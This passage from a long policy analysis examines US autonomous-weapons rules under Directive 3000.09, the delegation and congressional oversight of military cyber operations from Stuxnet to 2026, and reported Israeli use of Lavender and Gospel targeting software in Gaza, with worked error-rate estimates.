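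A waiver removes only the obligation to show senior officials that a weapon meets the directive's requirements. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment and pass the tests, its operators must have proper training, its owner must obtain a legal review, and whoever uses it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In principal-agent terms, the waiver removes monitoring without changing the instructions. That may be a sensible trade-off in a war that a new weapon could help win, but officials lose the monitoring just when the people building the weapon are under the most pressure to rush.

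### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same document sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, so the requirement can't mean that a person will approve each attack, though many people read it as promising that.

A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why people will use the weapon. A commander might exercise it by studying an area, confirming that it contains no civilian radars and releasing a munition to operate there for half an hour. The munition might then choose among several targets while the commander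 did something else.

In June 2026 a defence official described the directive incorrectly, telling NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text contains no such requirement, and its approval process would have little purpose if it did. The mistake may be innocent, but a legislator who believed the official would think the directive prohibits weapons that can be approved under it.

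Changes of wording have caused further confusion. The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition drops "human", but this has no practical effect because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The flexible standard is useful because it can suit different weapons. A fixed rule that someone must approve every shot would make a ship's missile defence useless, while a looser rule written for that defence would be too weak for a weapon that attacks vehicles in a town. But the flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when someone has broken the standard. The rule of "positive human control" over Patriot had the same weakness.

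### Five invented weapons

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first step is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether its owner intends it only for semi-autonomous use. The next is to check the exemptions for operator-supervised defence and non-lethal force. A weapon that meets none of these conditions needs review. The table applies the flowchart to five invented systems, none with an earlier approval.

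| System | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No, exempt as defence |
| A munition that searches a set area and attacks any enemy radar it finds | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A drone that follows and strikes a vehicle its operator picked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
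| A swarm of armed drones ordered to attack a "target group" | Depends on the group | Only if the group is a type and not a particular formation |
| Software that lists targets for officers to approve | Not a weapon system | No, outside the directive |

The ship's gun is the easiest case. It may fire faster than a person can react, but it is exempt from senior review because it defends against sudden missile attacks and the operator can intervene. If the Navy gave the gun a mode for firing at swimmers, the exemption would no longer apply because the gun would be selecting people as targets. The same gun on an uncrewed vessel would still avoid senior review, under the third exemption.

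The *radar hunter* needs review even if its search area is small and remote. Its operator has chosen a place and a kind of target, but under the directive a general class or type of target is not a specific target group. Adding a radio link so that the operator can call off the attack would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need review because it would not be defending anything. It would not need review if the operator had located one particular transmitter and sent the munition after it, because the munition would then be semi-autonomous, even if the hardware were the same. The need for review therefore depends heavily on the intended use, which could tempt a service to describe that use narrowly.

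When a drone follows a vehicle, the operator chooses the target, and the software only steers the drone and keeps the camera on the vehicle. The drone can keep doing this after the radio link fails and still count as semi-autonomous. The classification may change if the vehicle drives into a tunnel and a similar one comes out. If the drone is designed to search for a substitute, it is selecting a target and needs review. If it mistakes the second vehicle for the first, the directive would treat this as a failure, and testers should have measured how often it happens.

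The line between the two classes is thin, as the *swarm* shows. Under the glossary, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, so a swarm ordered to destroy the twelve tanks on a certain bridge is semi-autonomous, even if the drones decide among themselves which one hits which tank. The same swarm is autonomous if the order is to destroy every tank of a certain model in the valley.

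A delay can turn an order to attack a particular tank formation into an order to attack any similar tanks in the area. If an officer selected the formation 40 minutes ago and the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, they may now be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the officer saw them, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Drones searching that area will have to decide which tanks belong to the formation, and in practice may attack any that look similar. The programme office could still honestly document the weapon as semi-autonomous, because a person formally selected the formation.

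The *target-listing software* is not subject to senior review or the directive's testing rules because it is not a weapon system, though other Pentagon policies on AI still apply. This exclusion now covers some of the most consequential military software. NOTUS relays reports that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, helped organise about 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Such software stays outside the directive when an officer approves each target, even if each approval takes only a few seconds. If engineers connected the software to a launcher that fired at the targets it chose, without an operator selecting them, the combination would be an autonomous weapon.

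*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven sequence from finding to striking a target as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal usefully focuses on the decision rather than the hardware, but it would be hard to apply because much ordinary software, from mapping tools to databases of buildings, contributes to target selection. A workable version would probably have to cover only software that nominates specific targets.

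### The separate legal review

Legal review of new weapons is older than the directive. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the country as treaty law, but U.S. policy has required similar reviews since 1974.

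Under Directive 3000.09, the owning service must obtain a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify, including weapons exempt from senior review. American reviewers mainly ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether a specific rule prohibits it. For weapons that go to the three officials, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and another before fielding, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel.

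The legal review determines whether a weapon is lawful, but officials in the senior review can still reject a lawful weapon as too unreliable or politically dangerous. A weapon that passes legal review can also be used later in an unlawful attack, because whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive depends on where and when the attack happens.

Autonomy makes legal review harder to separate from testing. In an empty desert, a radar-hunting weapon may attack only military transmitters, but near a city it may find the radar of a civilian airport. A lawyer therefore needs to know how often it confuses military and civilian radars, in which surroundings, and whether a commander can reliably keep it away from the airport. Testers have to answer these questions, and a legal opinion based on weak tests will be weak however good its reasoning. Retraining the software may change the facts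 on which the opinion relies, which is presumably why the directive also requires a review of modifications.

Neither Article 36 nor the directive requires a government to publish its reviews, and the lawyers who review a weapon work for the government that wants it. Their independence can help a defence secretary who wants honest advice, but it gives a legislator or a foreign government little reason to trust the reviews.

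### The record of reviews

In 2019, seven years after the process began, the department reportedly stated that it had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. It has disclosed very little since. In 2023 a spokesperson would not discuss the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon was still disclosing little in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. The Pentagon also has not disclosed how often it has used the waiver.

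If the 2019 statement was accurate, there are at least three possible explanations. The services may not have wanted weapons that needed review. They may have changed designs, or only the descriptions of designs, to stay within an exemption. Or they may have kept projects that would have needed review at the research stage, where none is required. The first explanation would mean that there was little for the policy to cover. The second could be a success if engineers added real human control to avoid the review, or a failure if they only changed the paperwork.

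The number of approved autonomous weapons does not show whether the services submit every weapon they should for review. Suppose a service builds ten weapons, two of which should go to the three officials. It could submit both and have them rejected, or it could classify both as semi-autonomous and field them. The number of approved autonomous weapons would be zero either way. To tell the cases apart, an outsider would need the exemption documents for all ten weapons, and the directive does not require the department to publish them or send them to Congress.

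The Pentagon has a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who knows when a weapon acts autonomously can design decoys to fool it. But the department could publish how many weapons it reviewed, approved and rejected each year, and how many reviews it waived, without revealing how any of the weapons worked. Congress now gets a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but voters still do not know whether the three officials have ever rejected one.

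The public knows equally little about the department's use of the newest software. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* stated that the department was not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon, wording that does not rule out secret use.

### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons since 2012, considers the directive inadequate. It has objected that the department can waive or rewrite its own policy, that the policy does not bind the CIA or other agencies, and that "human judgment" is weaker than the "meaningful human control" it wants a treaty to guarantee. The Congressional Research Service reports that some 165 nongovernmental organisations and about 30 countries have called for a ban, citing operational risk, concerns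 about accountability and doubts that such weapons can comply with the law of war.

The directive's text supports these objections. It is an internal instruction, and the official who can waive its senior review holds the same post as the officials who issued it. It is less clear whether a treaty would do better. A treaty would apply to more governments, but inspectors would struggle to prove that a drone's software had selected a target if its owner claimed that a person had.

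Defenders of the directive, including Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version, see it as a procedure for making hard decisions, not as a substitute for a ban. Without a procedure, a cautious officer might reject a useful weapon because its legal status seemed unclear, while a bolder officer might go ahead without telling anybody. Sending both officers to the same three officials should reduce both errors, provided the officers classify their weapons honestly.

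Horowitz, who helped update the policy under President Biden, told NOTUS that it was drafted to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about another revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. That trust has some basis, since commanders have little use for a drone that attacks their own troops, and the services have more experience with dangerous machinery than almost anyone.

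The Patriot case counts against that argument, because the Army wanted Patriot to be reliable too, yet sent it to Iraq with known faults. The military's interest in weapons that work also protects soldiers more than foreign civilians, whose deaths may not be counted as a malfunction. Horowitz trusts the military, but not enough to leave everything to internal policy, and he favours legislation to secure the human role in decisions about force.

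The two sides disagree mainly about where to put the burden of proof. Campaigners want a government to show in advance that a person controls the attack. Defenders would let a machine choose targets if testing and limits on its use make the results acceptable to senior officials. Evidence about error rates could narrow this disagreement, but much of that evidence is in classified test reports.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

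Until 2026, revisions to the directive were rare and fairly modest. Horowitz called the January 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave the same bureaucratic reason and also cited changes in the department and the world. Horowitz's description fits most of the text, though the new exemption for weapons that defend drones was more than a clarification.

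The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, put the directive on a much faster schedule. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and requires the secretary to review the directive every year after that. The update must account for rapidly changing AI, respect the chain of command and conform to the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

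The same memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not order the secretary to keep or remove the requirement for appropriate human judgment. An official could use it to justify either a modest update or the end of senior review for whole classes of weapons. A classified annex was due by the same deadline, so even a published directive might not contain all the rules.

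*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations) describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. This matches the existing directive, under which every reviewer works for the department. But the chain of command can hold someone accountable only for what its senior members learn about, and if an update widened the exemptions, fewer programmes would have to inform them.

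Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, raised this danger in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by software's targeting recommendations. He also argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allies so that their governments would withdraw American access to bases. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he wanted answers by 26 June and asked whether the department's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. About a week after the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

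The revision could still be careful despite its short deadline. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy in this field can be outdated within six months, and according to the CSIS analysis, the memorandum ties the directive to a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews could let officials correct an ambiguous phrase such as "target group" before it became established in practice. They would also give each administration a yearly opportunity to relax the rules, and programme offices could delay a difficult submission in the hope that the next version would be easier to satisfy.

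The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite of the directive, and Tan still called the update pending in late July. By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no version newer than the January 2023 text appears to have been published. The department must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it does not have to tell the public at the same time.

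## Military cyber operations: authority delegated by secret order

Stuxnet was a computer worm built to wreck centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant had no internet connection, so once inside, the worm had to find the computers that ran the centrifuges and start the damage without human direction. In the summer of 2010, security researchers discovered it on computers around the world. Directive 3000.09 has excluded cyber capabilities since 2012, so presidents have governed cyber weapons through separate orders, most of them secret.

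### What Obama heard about the worm

The best-known account, the journalist David Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), describes a joint American and Israeli programme that President Bush approved in 2006. Engineers tested a worm on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, which were the same type as Iran's. Obama kept the programme, received updates every few weeks and authorised each next step. He supervised it much more closely than the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan, which he did not approve one by one.

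In the summer of 2010 three officials, including CIA director Leon Panetta, told Obama that the worm had escaped. They said that an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer inside the plant. When the engineer later went online, the worm did not detect the change of network and began copying itself across the internet. One of the officials added, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis," but did not know whether Americans had taken part. Vice President Biden was sure Israel was to blame. Sanger concluded that it was unclear who had introduced the error.

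Obama asked whether the worm could do damage outside the plant and received hedged answers. He also asked whether to shut the programme down, but let the attacks continue. Within a week, another version of the worm temporarily disabled almost 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?*, Sanger's sources were all anonymous, but officials separately confirmed the main points of his account to the Washington Post. The claim that the worm escaped from Natanz is more doubtful. The worm kept a log of the machines it passed through, and Liam O'Murchu, a researcher at the security company Symantec, concluded from it that every infection began outside Natanz. Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, adds that the attackers first infected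 five Iranian organisations with close links to the nuclear programme, and that errors and design flaws then let the worm spread widely from one of them.

A log is better evidence than memories of a meeting, so the officials probably gave Obama a wrong explanation, though they may well have believed it. Sanger told WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that he and his colleagues had since learned they "had it backward" when they first assumed that the attackers released the worm outside the plant, but that first assumption now looks closer to the truth.

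Regardless of where the worm escaped, Obama's power to approve or refuse each attack was a poor check on the code, because he could not assess changes that nobody had told him about. If the briefer was right, a partner government had altered a weapon that the president was authorising, and senior American officials could not say whether their own people had helped.

### Presidential Policy Directive 20

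In October 2012 Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. It acknowledged that even a subtle operation might have effects far from its target. The president had to approve any operation "reasonably likely" to have *significant consequences*, which meant loss of life, significant property damage, significant retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its economy or foreign policy. With narrow exceptions, he also had to approve operations likely to have effects inside the United States.

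Below that threshold, an agency had to coordinate its plans with other departments, including the State Department, and with the CIA's chief of station in each country where it expected the operation to have effects. The government was supposed to obtain those countries' consent unless an exception applied. Policy disputes went first to a working group, then to a more senior interagency meeting, then to the deputies of cabinet members and finally to the cabinet members. Officials at each level had to consider matters such as the risk of retaliation, the loss of intelligence and the example the operation would set for other states.

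A weakness of the system, which Directive 3000.09 shares, was that the head of the agency that wanted to carry out an operation decided whether significant consequences were likely, and so whether the president had to approve it. An agency could send the president too much out of caution, or convince itself that nothing serious would happen because it was eager to act. Agencies did have to report to the president each year on what they had done and how well it had worked.

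PPD-20 also delegated some authority in advance. The defence secretary could act without prior approval against an imminent threat or an attack under way, if the response was limited, non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences. The secretary then had to inform the president as soon as feasible.

The privacy group EPIC (2013) asked the National Security Agency for the directive, but the agency refused the request, and the White House released only a summary. The full text became public when it leaked in June 2013.

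### Moving the decision down

President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which was also classified. The Pentagon's general counsel later described it as allowing the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in the New York Times that the memorandum gave General Paul Nakasone, then head of the military's Cyber Command, far more freedom to attack without presidential approval (reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid*, 2019).

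Congress loosened the rules in the same month. Covert action requires a written presidential finding, but, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) explains, "traditional military activities" do not. The defence law of August 2018 placed clandestine military cyber operations in that category, so the defence secretary could order many of them without seeking the president's approval. Legislators who later complained about the memorandum had therefore helped to delegate these decisions.

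Supporters of delegation argued that the old process was too slow to be useful. Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff to the defence secretary, said he could count the Defense Department's offensive cyber operations on one hand. A White House cybersecurity official said the new framework was much quicker and had led to "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. Around the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command used its new authority to disrupt the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had run a large influence campaign during the 2016 election.

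Delay matters in cyber operations because access to an enemy's network is perishable. Suppose, with an invented figure, that defenders have a 10 per cent chance each week of finding and closing the way in. The probability that it is still open after *n* weeks is

P(open) = 0.9ⁿ

If an operation is approved in one week, there is a 90 per cent chance that the way in is still open. After eight weeks of meetings, the chance is about 43 per cent, and the people who spent months gaining access may have to start again.

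Faster decisions may be less dangerous here than they would be with missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* argues that cyber conflict tends to dampen itself, because a victim needs time to identify the attacker and may not have the right tool and access ready for a reply. If so, quick escalation is less likely, but code could still spread to bystanders.

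The small number of operations under Obama is weaker evidence of paralysis than it looks, because a president who wants few attacks will approve few under any process. Obama was reluctant to strike back at Russia partly because he feared that American infrastructure was more vulnerable than Russia's, and his intelligence officials did not want to expose their best tools. Most of the praise for the new rules came from people who had gained authority under them, and speed is not evidence that the operations achieved much. Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat who supported giving Cyber Command more freedom, kept asking for measures of success beyond the number of operations.

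### Congress asks to read the memorandum

Langevin chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw military cyber operations, but he had not read the rules for them. In February 2019 he and three other leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, two of them Republicans, asked Trump for NSPM-13. They wanted to see whether it still required agencies to consult one another before an attack. The White House did not provide it. A senior official told Roll Call (*House demands to see Trump’s cyberwarfare directive*, 2019) that the administration kept Congress "appropriately informed", but the official did not say why it was withholding the memorandum.

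Langevin could not remember the executive withholding a document of such importance from Congress, but the practice was old. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites a 1992 investigation by Congress's auditors, which found that none of the relevant committees regularly received copies of national security directives. The Senate was less concerned than the House. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the Senate's cyber subcommittee, was content with the briefings he had received, although someone who hears only a briefing cannot tell what was left out.

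In July 2019 the House voted to demand every presidential memorandum on military cyber operations. Later that month Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said the administration had apparently agreed to share the documents, according to i360Gov's *Will Congress Finally See Withheld Cyber Documents?* Members still had not seen them when Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal 2020 that December. The law required the administration to give Congress access. It also requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees within 15 days of receiving any delegated presidential authority over cyber operations, and to send Congress a yearly report on named operations.

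Members read NSPM-13 in early 2020. Langevin said in MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy* that this had taken more than 17 months, but that he was now "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". The memorandum may therefore have been reasonable all along, but the House's overseers had no way to know that during those 17 months.

Trump had meanwhile reserved a right to withhold the yearly report. His *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (Trump, 2019) lists the reporting requirement among dozens of provisions that he would apply consistently with his authority to control information. The statement is boilerplate and does not refuse any particular report, so Inside Cybersecurity's *Trump raises 'constitutional concerns' over requirement to report on military cyber operations* goes too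 far in presenting it as an assertion of executive privilege to withhold this one. He did not list the 15-day notice, through which Congress would learn of the next order like NSPM-13.

### The 48-hour notice

Congress now has several ways to learn about military cyber operations. The main duties to inform it are in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* and the sections that follow.

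| What the Pentagon must report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A "sensitive" cyber operation | 48 hours after it |
| The use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon | 48 hours after it |
| New authority that the president delegates to the defence secretary | 15 days |
| A plan the secretary approves under that authority, with a list of countries | 15 days |
| Military cyber operations of the past quarter | Quarterly briefing |
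| Named operations of the past year | 1 March |

Congress receives the 48-hour notice too late to object to an operation, and the notice is required only for operations defined as sensitive. Under the U.S. Code, these are generally operations that the armed forces aim at a terrorist group or at a country that the United States is not openly fighting. They must also carry at least a medium risk of problems such as harm to bystanders, unintended detection or political retaliation. The secretary can add other operations.

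The law relies on an assessment in the operation's own plan to judge the risk of retaliation. If planners rate every risk as low, Congress may hear nothing until the quarterly briefing. If a low rating proves wrong and bystanders are harmed, that harm may still trigger a notice, but only if somebody discovers it. Congress could not have relied on such a notice to learn of Stuxnet's spread, since security companies found the worm and officials could not say what it might do.

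Operations that plant code for later use may not require the notice either. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the law does not change oversight of operations that prepare for a later conventional attack. Covert actions are also exempt and are reported to the intelligence committees instead. That exemption became more important when a separate Trump order, mentioned in USIP's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War*, widened the CIA's authority to launch cyberattacks.

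### Russia's power grid, and a president whom officials hesitated to brief

On 15 June 2019, while the House was still waiting for NSPM-13, Sanger and Perlroth reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's electricity grid. Some officials called this a warning to Moscow, and others called it preparation for war. The operation appears to have relied on the 2018 law rather than NSPM-13.

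Two administration officials believed that nobody had briefed Trump in any detail. Pentagon and intelligence officials described "broad hesitation" about briefing him. They feared that he might countermand the operation or discuss it with foreign officials, as in 2017, when he mentioned a sensitive operation in Syria to Russia's foreign minister. They added that the new law made a briefing unnecessary.

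Trump called the article "a virtual act of Treason" and "ALSO, NOT TRUE!" on Twitter, according to the blogger pbokelly (2019). He gave no evidence for the denial, according to *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. Russian news agencies quoted an unnamed security source who said that Russia had found and stopped American attempts to attack its infrastructure. The Pentagon called the article inaccurate without explaining how. But National Security Council officials had told the newspaper that they had no security concerns about the article's details, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's accusation of treason.

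Trump's denial is weak evidence that the operation did not take place, because he would also have thought the story false if he had not heard of it. The claim that officials kept details from him depends on anonymous sources, some of whom were reporting only what they believed, and he may have received an outline.

If the sources were right, this comes closer to shirking than anything the Patriot crews did. The law let the defence secretary act without asking the president, but a president who delegates authority can normally take it back. Officials who stay silent so that he will not countermand them deprive him of that power, even if every order they give is legal. The officials' fear of a leak was more defensible, since a careless remark could have exposed the operation to its target, but acting on that fear still meant that unelected officials decided what the commander-in-chief could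 safely know.

Congress also lacked information. The White House withheld the rules from legislators without giving a reason, so the armed services committees were entitled to quarterly briefings on operations carried out under rules they had not read. Trump had signed the rules, but in the first half of 2019 officials reportedly withheld details of operations from him because they feared what he would do with the information. Neither he nor the committees could easily compare what the rules allowed with what Cyber Command was doing.

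### The rules by 2026

In 2022 the Biden administration moved to revise NSPM-13 and give the State Department a say in decisions about cyber operations. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, objected that extra review "in the midst of the execution phase" would endanger national security, according to SC Media's *Reduced DoD cyber oversight criticized*. Gallagher had a point about timing, because an objection halfway through an operation may ruin it. But if diplomats see only the general plan, they may not learn which country's networks the operation will affect.

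In April 2026, PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations* summarised a version of the law that still included the 48-hour duty but not yet the changes from the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Another provision of the U.S. Code gives the president seven days to send new directives, with their classified annexes, to the intelligence committees and the defence appropriators. According to PolicyRisk's *Submission of Covered Documents and Classified Annexes*, this provision covers annexes that direct or restrict the intelligence agencies. The provision might have spared Congress much of the wait for NSPM-13, but it does not name the armed services committees, whose leaders had asked for that memorandum.

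On 12 August 2026 Trump extended the delegation to companies through a presidential memorandum with a classified annex. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a programme in which vetted American contractors will spy on and attack foreign criminal groups online, under the government's direction. A company needs express written approval before an operation that damages or disrupts a target's systems, according to the legal analysis *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which compares the approval process to NSPM-13's.

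The official who signs that approval will depend on the contractor to say what its code does and where it might spread. Infosecurity Magazine reported that federal law enforcement agencies will work with the companies. The 48-hour notice law covers only operations by the armed forces, so it would not require anyone to tell Congress if a contractor working for one of those agencies disabled the wrong network.

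## Target-selection software in Gaza

For the CIA's signature strikes, analysts compared the calls and movements of unknown men with those of known militants. In the war that followed Hamas's attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used software to make similar comparisons for most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Officers still approved the strikes, so the software was decision support. Directive 3000.09 would not require a weapons review for such software, even if the directive applied to Israel.

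### Scores, thresholds and a voice check

The best-known account is *‘Lavender’*, which the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published in April 2024 with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

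Engineers trained Lavender on data about known operatives, and it then searched the population for people with similar characteristics. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had suggested characteristics that such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These signs are less useful in a war, when ordinary people flee their homes and lose or lend their phones. According to a source who worked with the data science team, the training data also included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. This made Lavender more likely to give a high rating to civilians with similar call patterns.

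People whose rating passed a threshold could be targeted and killed, and officers changed the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets." He said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, and that Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. Four of the six sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak.

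At first officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that 90 per cent had been marked correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, confirming that the voice on the phone was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions allowed more than 100 for a senior commander.

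A second system, the Gospel, marks buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza previously. A source from the unit that prepared targets said superiors judged the staff by how many they generated. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or over 300 a day.

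### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account of Lavender in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the "system" the newspaper described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom officers could attack. According to the IDF, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and further restrictions in IDF directives. Commanders then had to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, not by category, using the information available beforehand. The IDF said it did not carry out strikes when the expected harm was excessive.

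The IDF also argued that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries and that aircraft systems make them precise by calculating a release point, though it said the clear majority of its munitions were guided. It said it chose munitions to suit each target and its surroundings, and tried to reduce harm to civilians as far as conditions allowed. It also said that members of organised armed groups are lawful targets and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. It accused Hamas of using civilians as shields and of operating from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. The IDF said it investigates exceptional incidents and "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

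One part of the denial conflicts with an Israeli officer's earlier statement. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that the army had used in May 2021 to find "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people take the final decisions. The machine is software for predicting who is a militant, whatever it is called. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF also does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

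Other testimony partly supports the IDF. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley and colleagues, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It describes Lavender as one of several databases that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

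The most likely explanation is that practice varied between units, as at least eight officers told the Times, and that +972's sources worked in the less careful ones. A rule requiring independent examination may well have existed, but commanders who wanted more targets each day had little reason to check whether anyone followed it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test either side's claims without access to the systems.

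### What 20 seconds can catch

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and one in ten was a mistake, the number wrongly listed was

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not the number of people wrongly killed. One source said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save munitions.

If the sample contained 400 people, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent because of sampling error alone, which would mean roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people were wrongly listed. The list reached its peak of 37,000 only with a low threshold. People with lower ratings are less likely to be militants, so an error rate measured at a stricter threshold would be too low for the longest list. A rough comparison also suggests a higher error rate. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender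 had correctly identified 33,300, more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel said Hamas had. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had identified a very large share of both groups.

The sample check also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which includes people who do not fight for it. A checker who counted a civil defence worker as affiliated would have marked the identification as correct.

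As with Patriot, an error rate that sounds low can still produce many mistakes. The 3,700 errors are only about one for every 600 of the 2.27 million residents outside the 33,300.

At 20 seconds each, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. Listening for a male voice could catch women and girls listed by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that they made up a fifth of 3,700 mistakes. The officer would remove 740 names and approve the other 2,960. B. said that the most common mistake involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. An officer who heard a male voice would not detect this, or a confusion between two men with the same name and nickname, or a police officer whose calls resembled a militant's.

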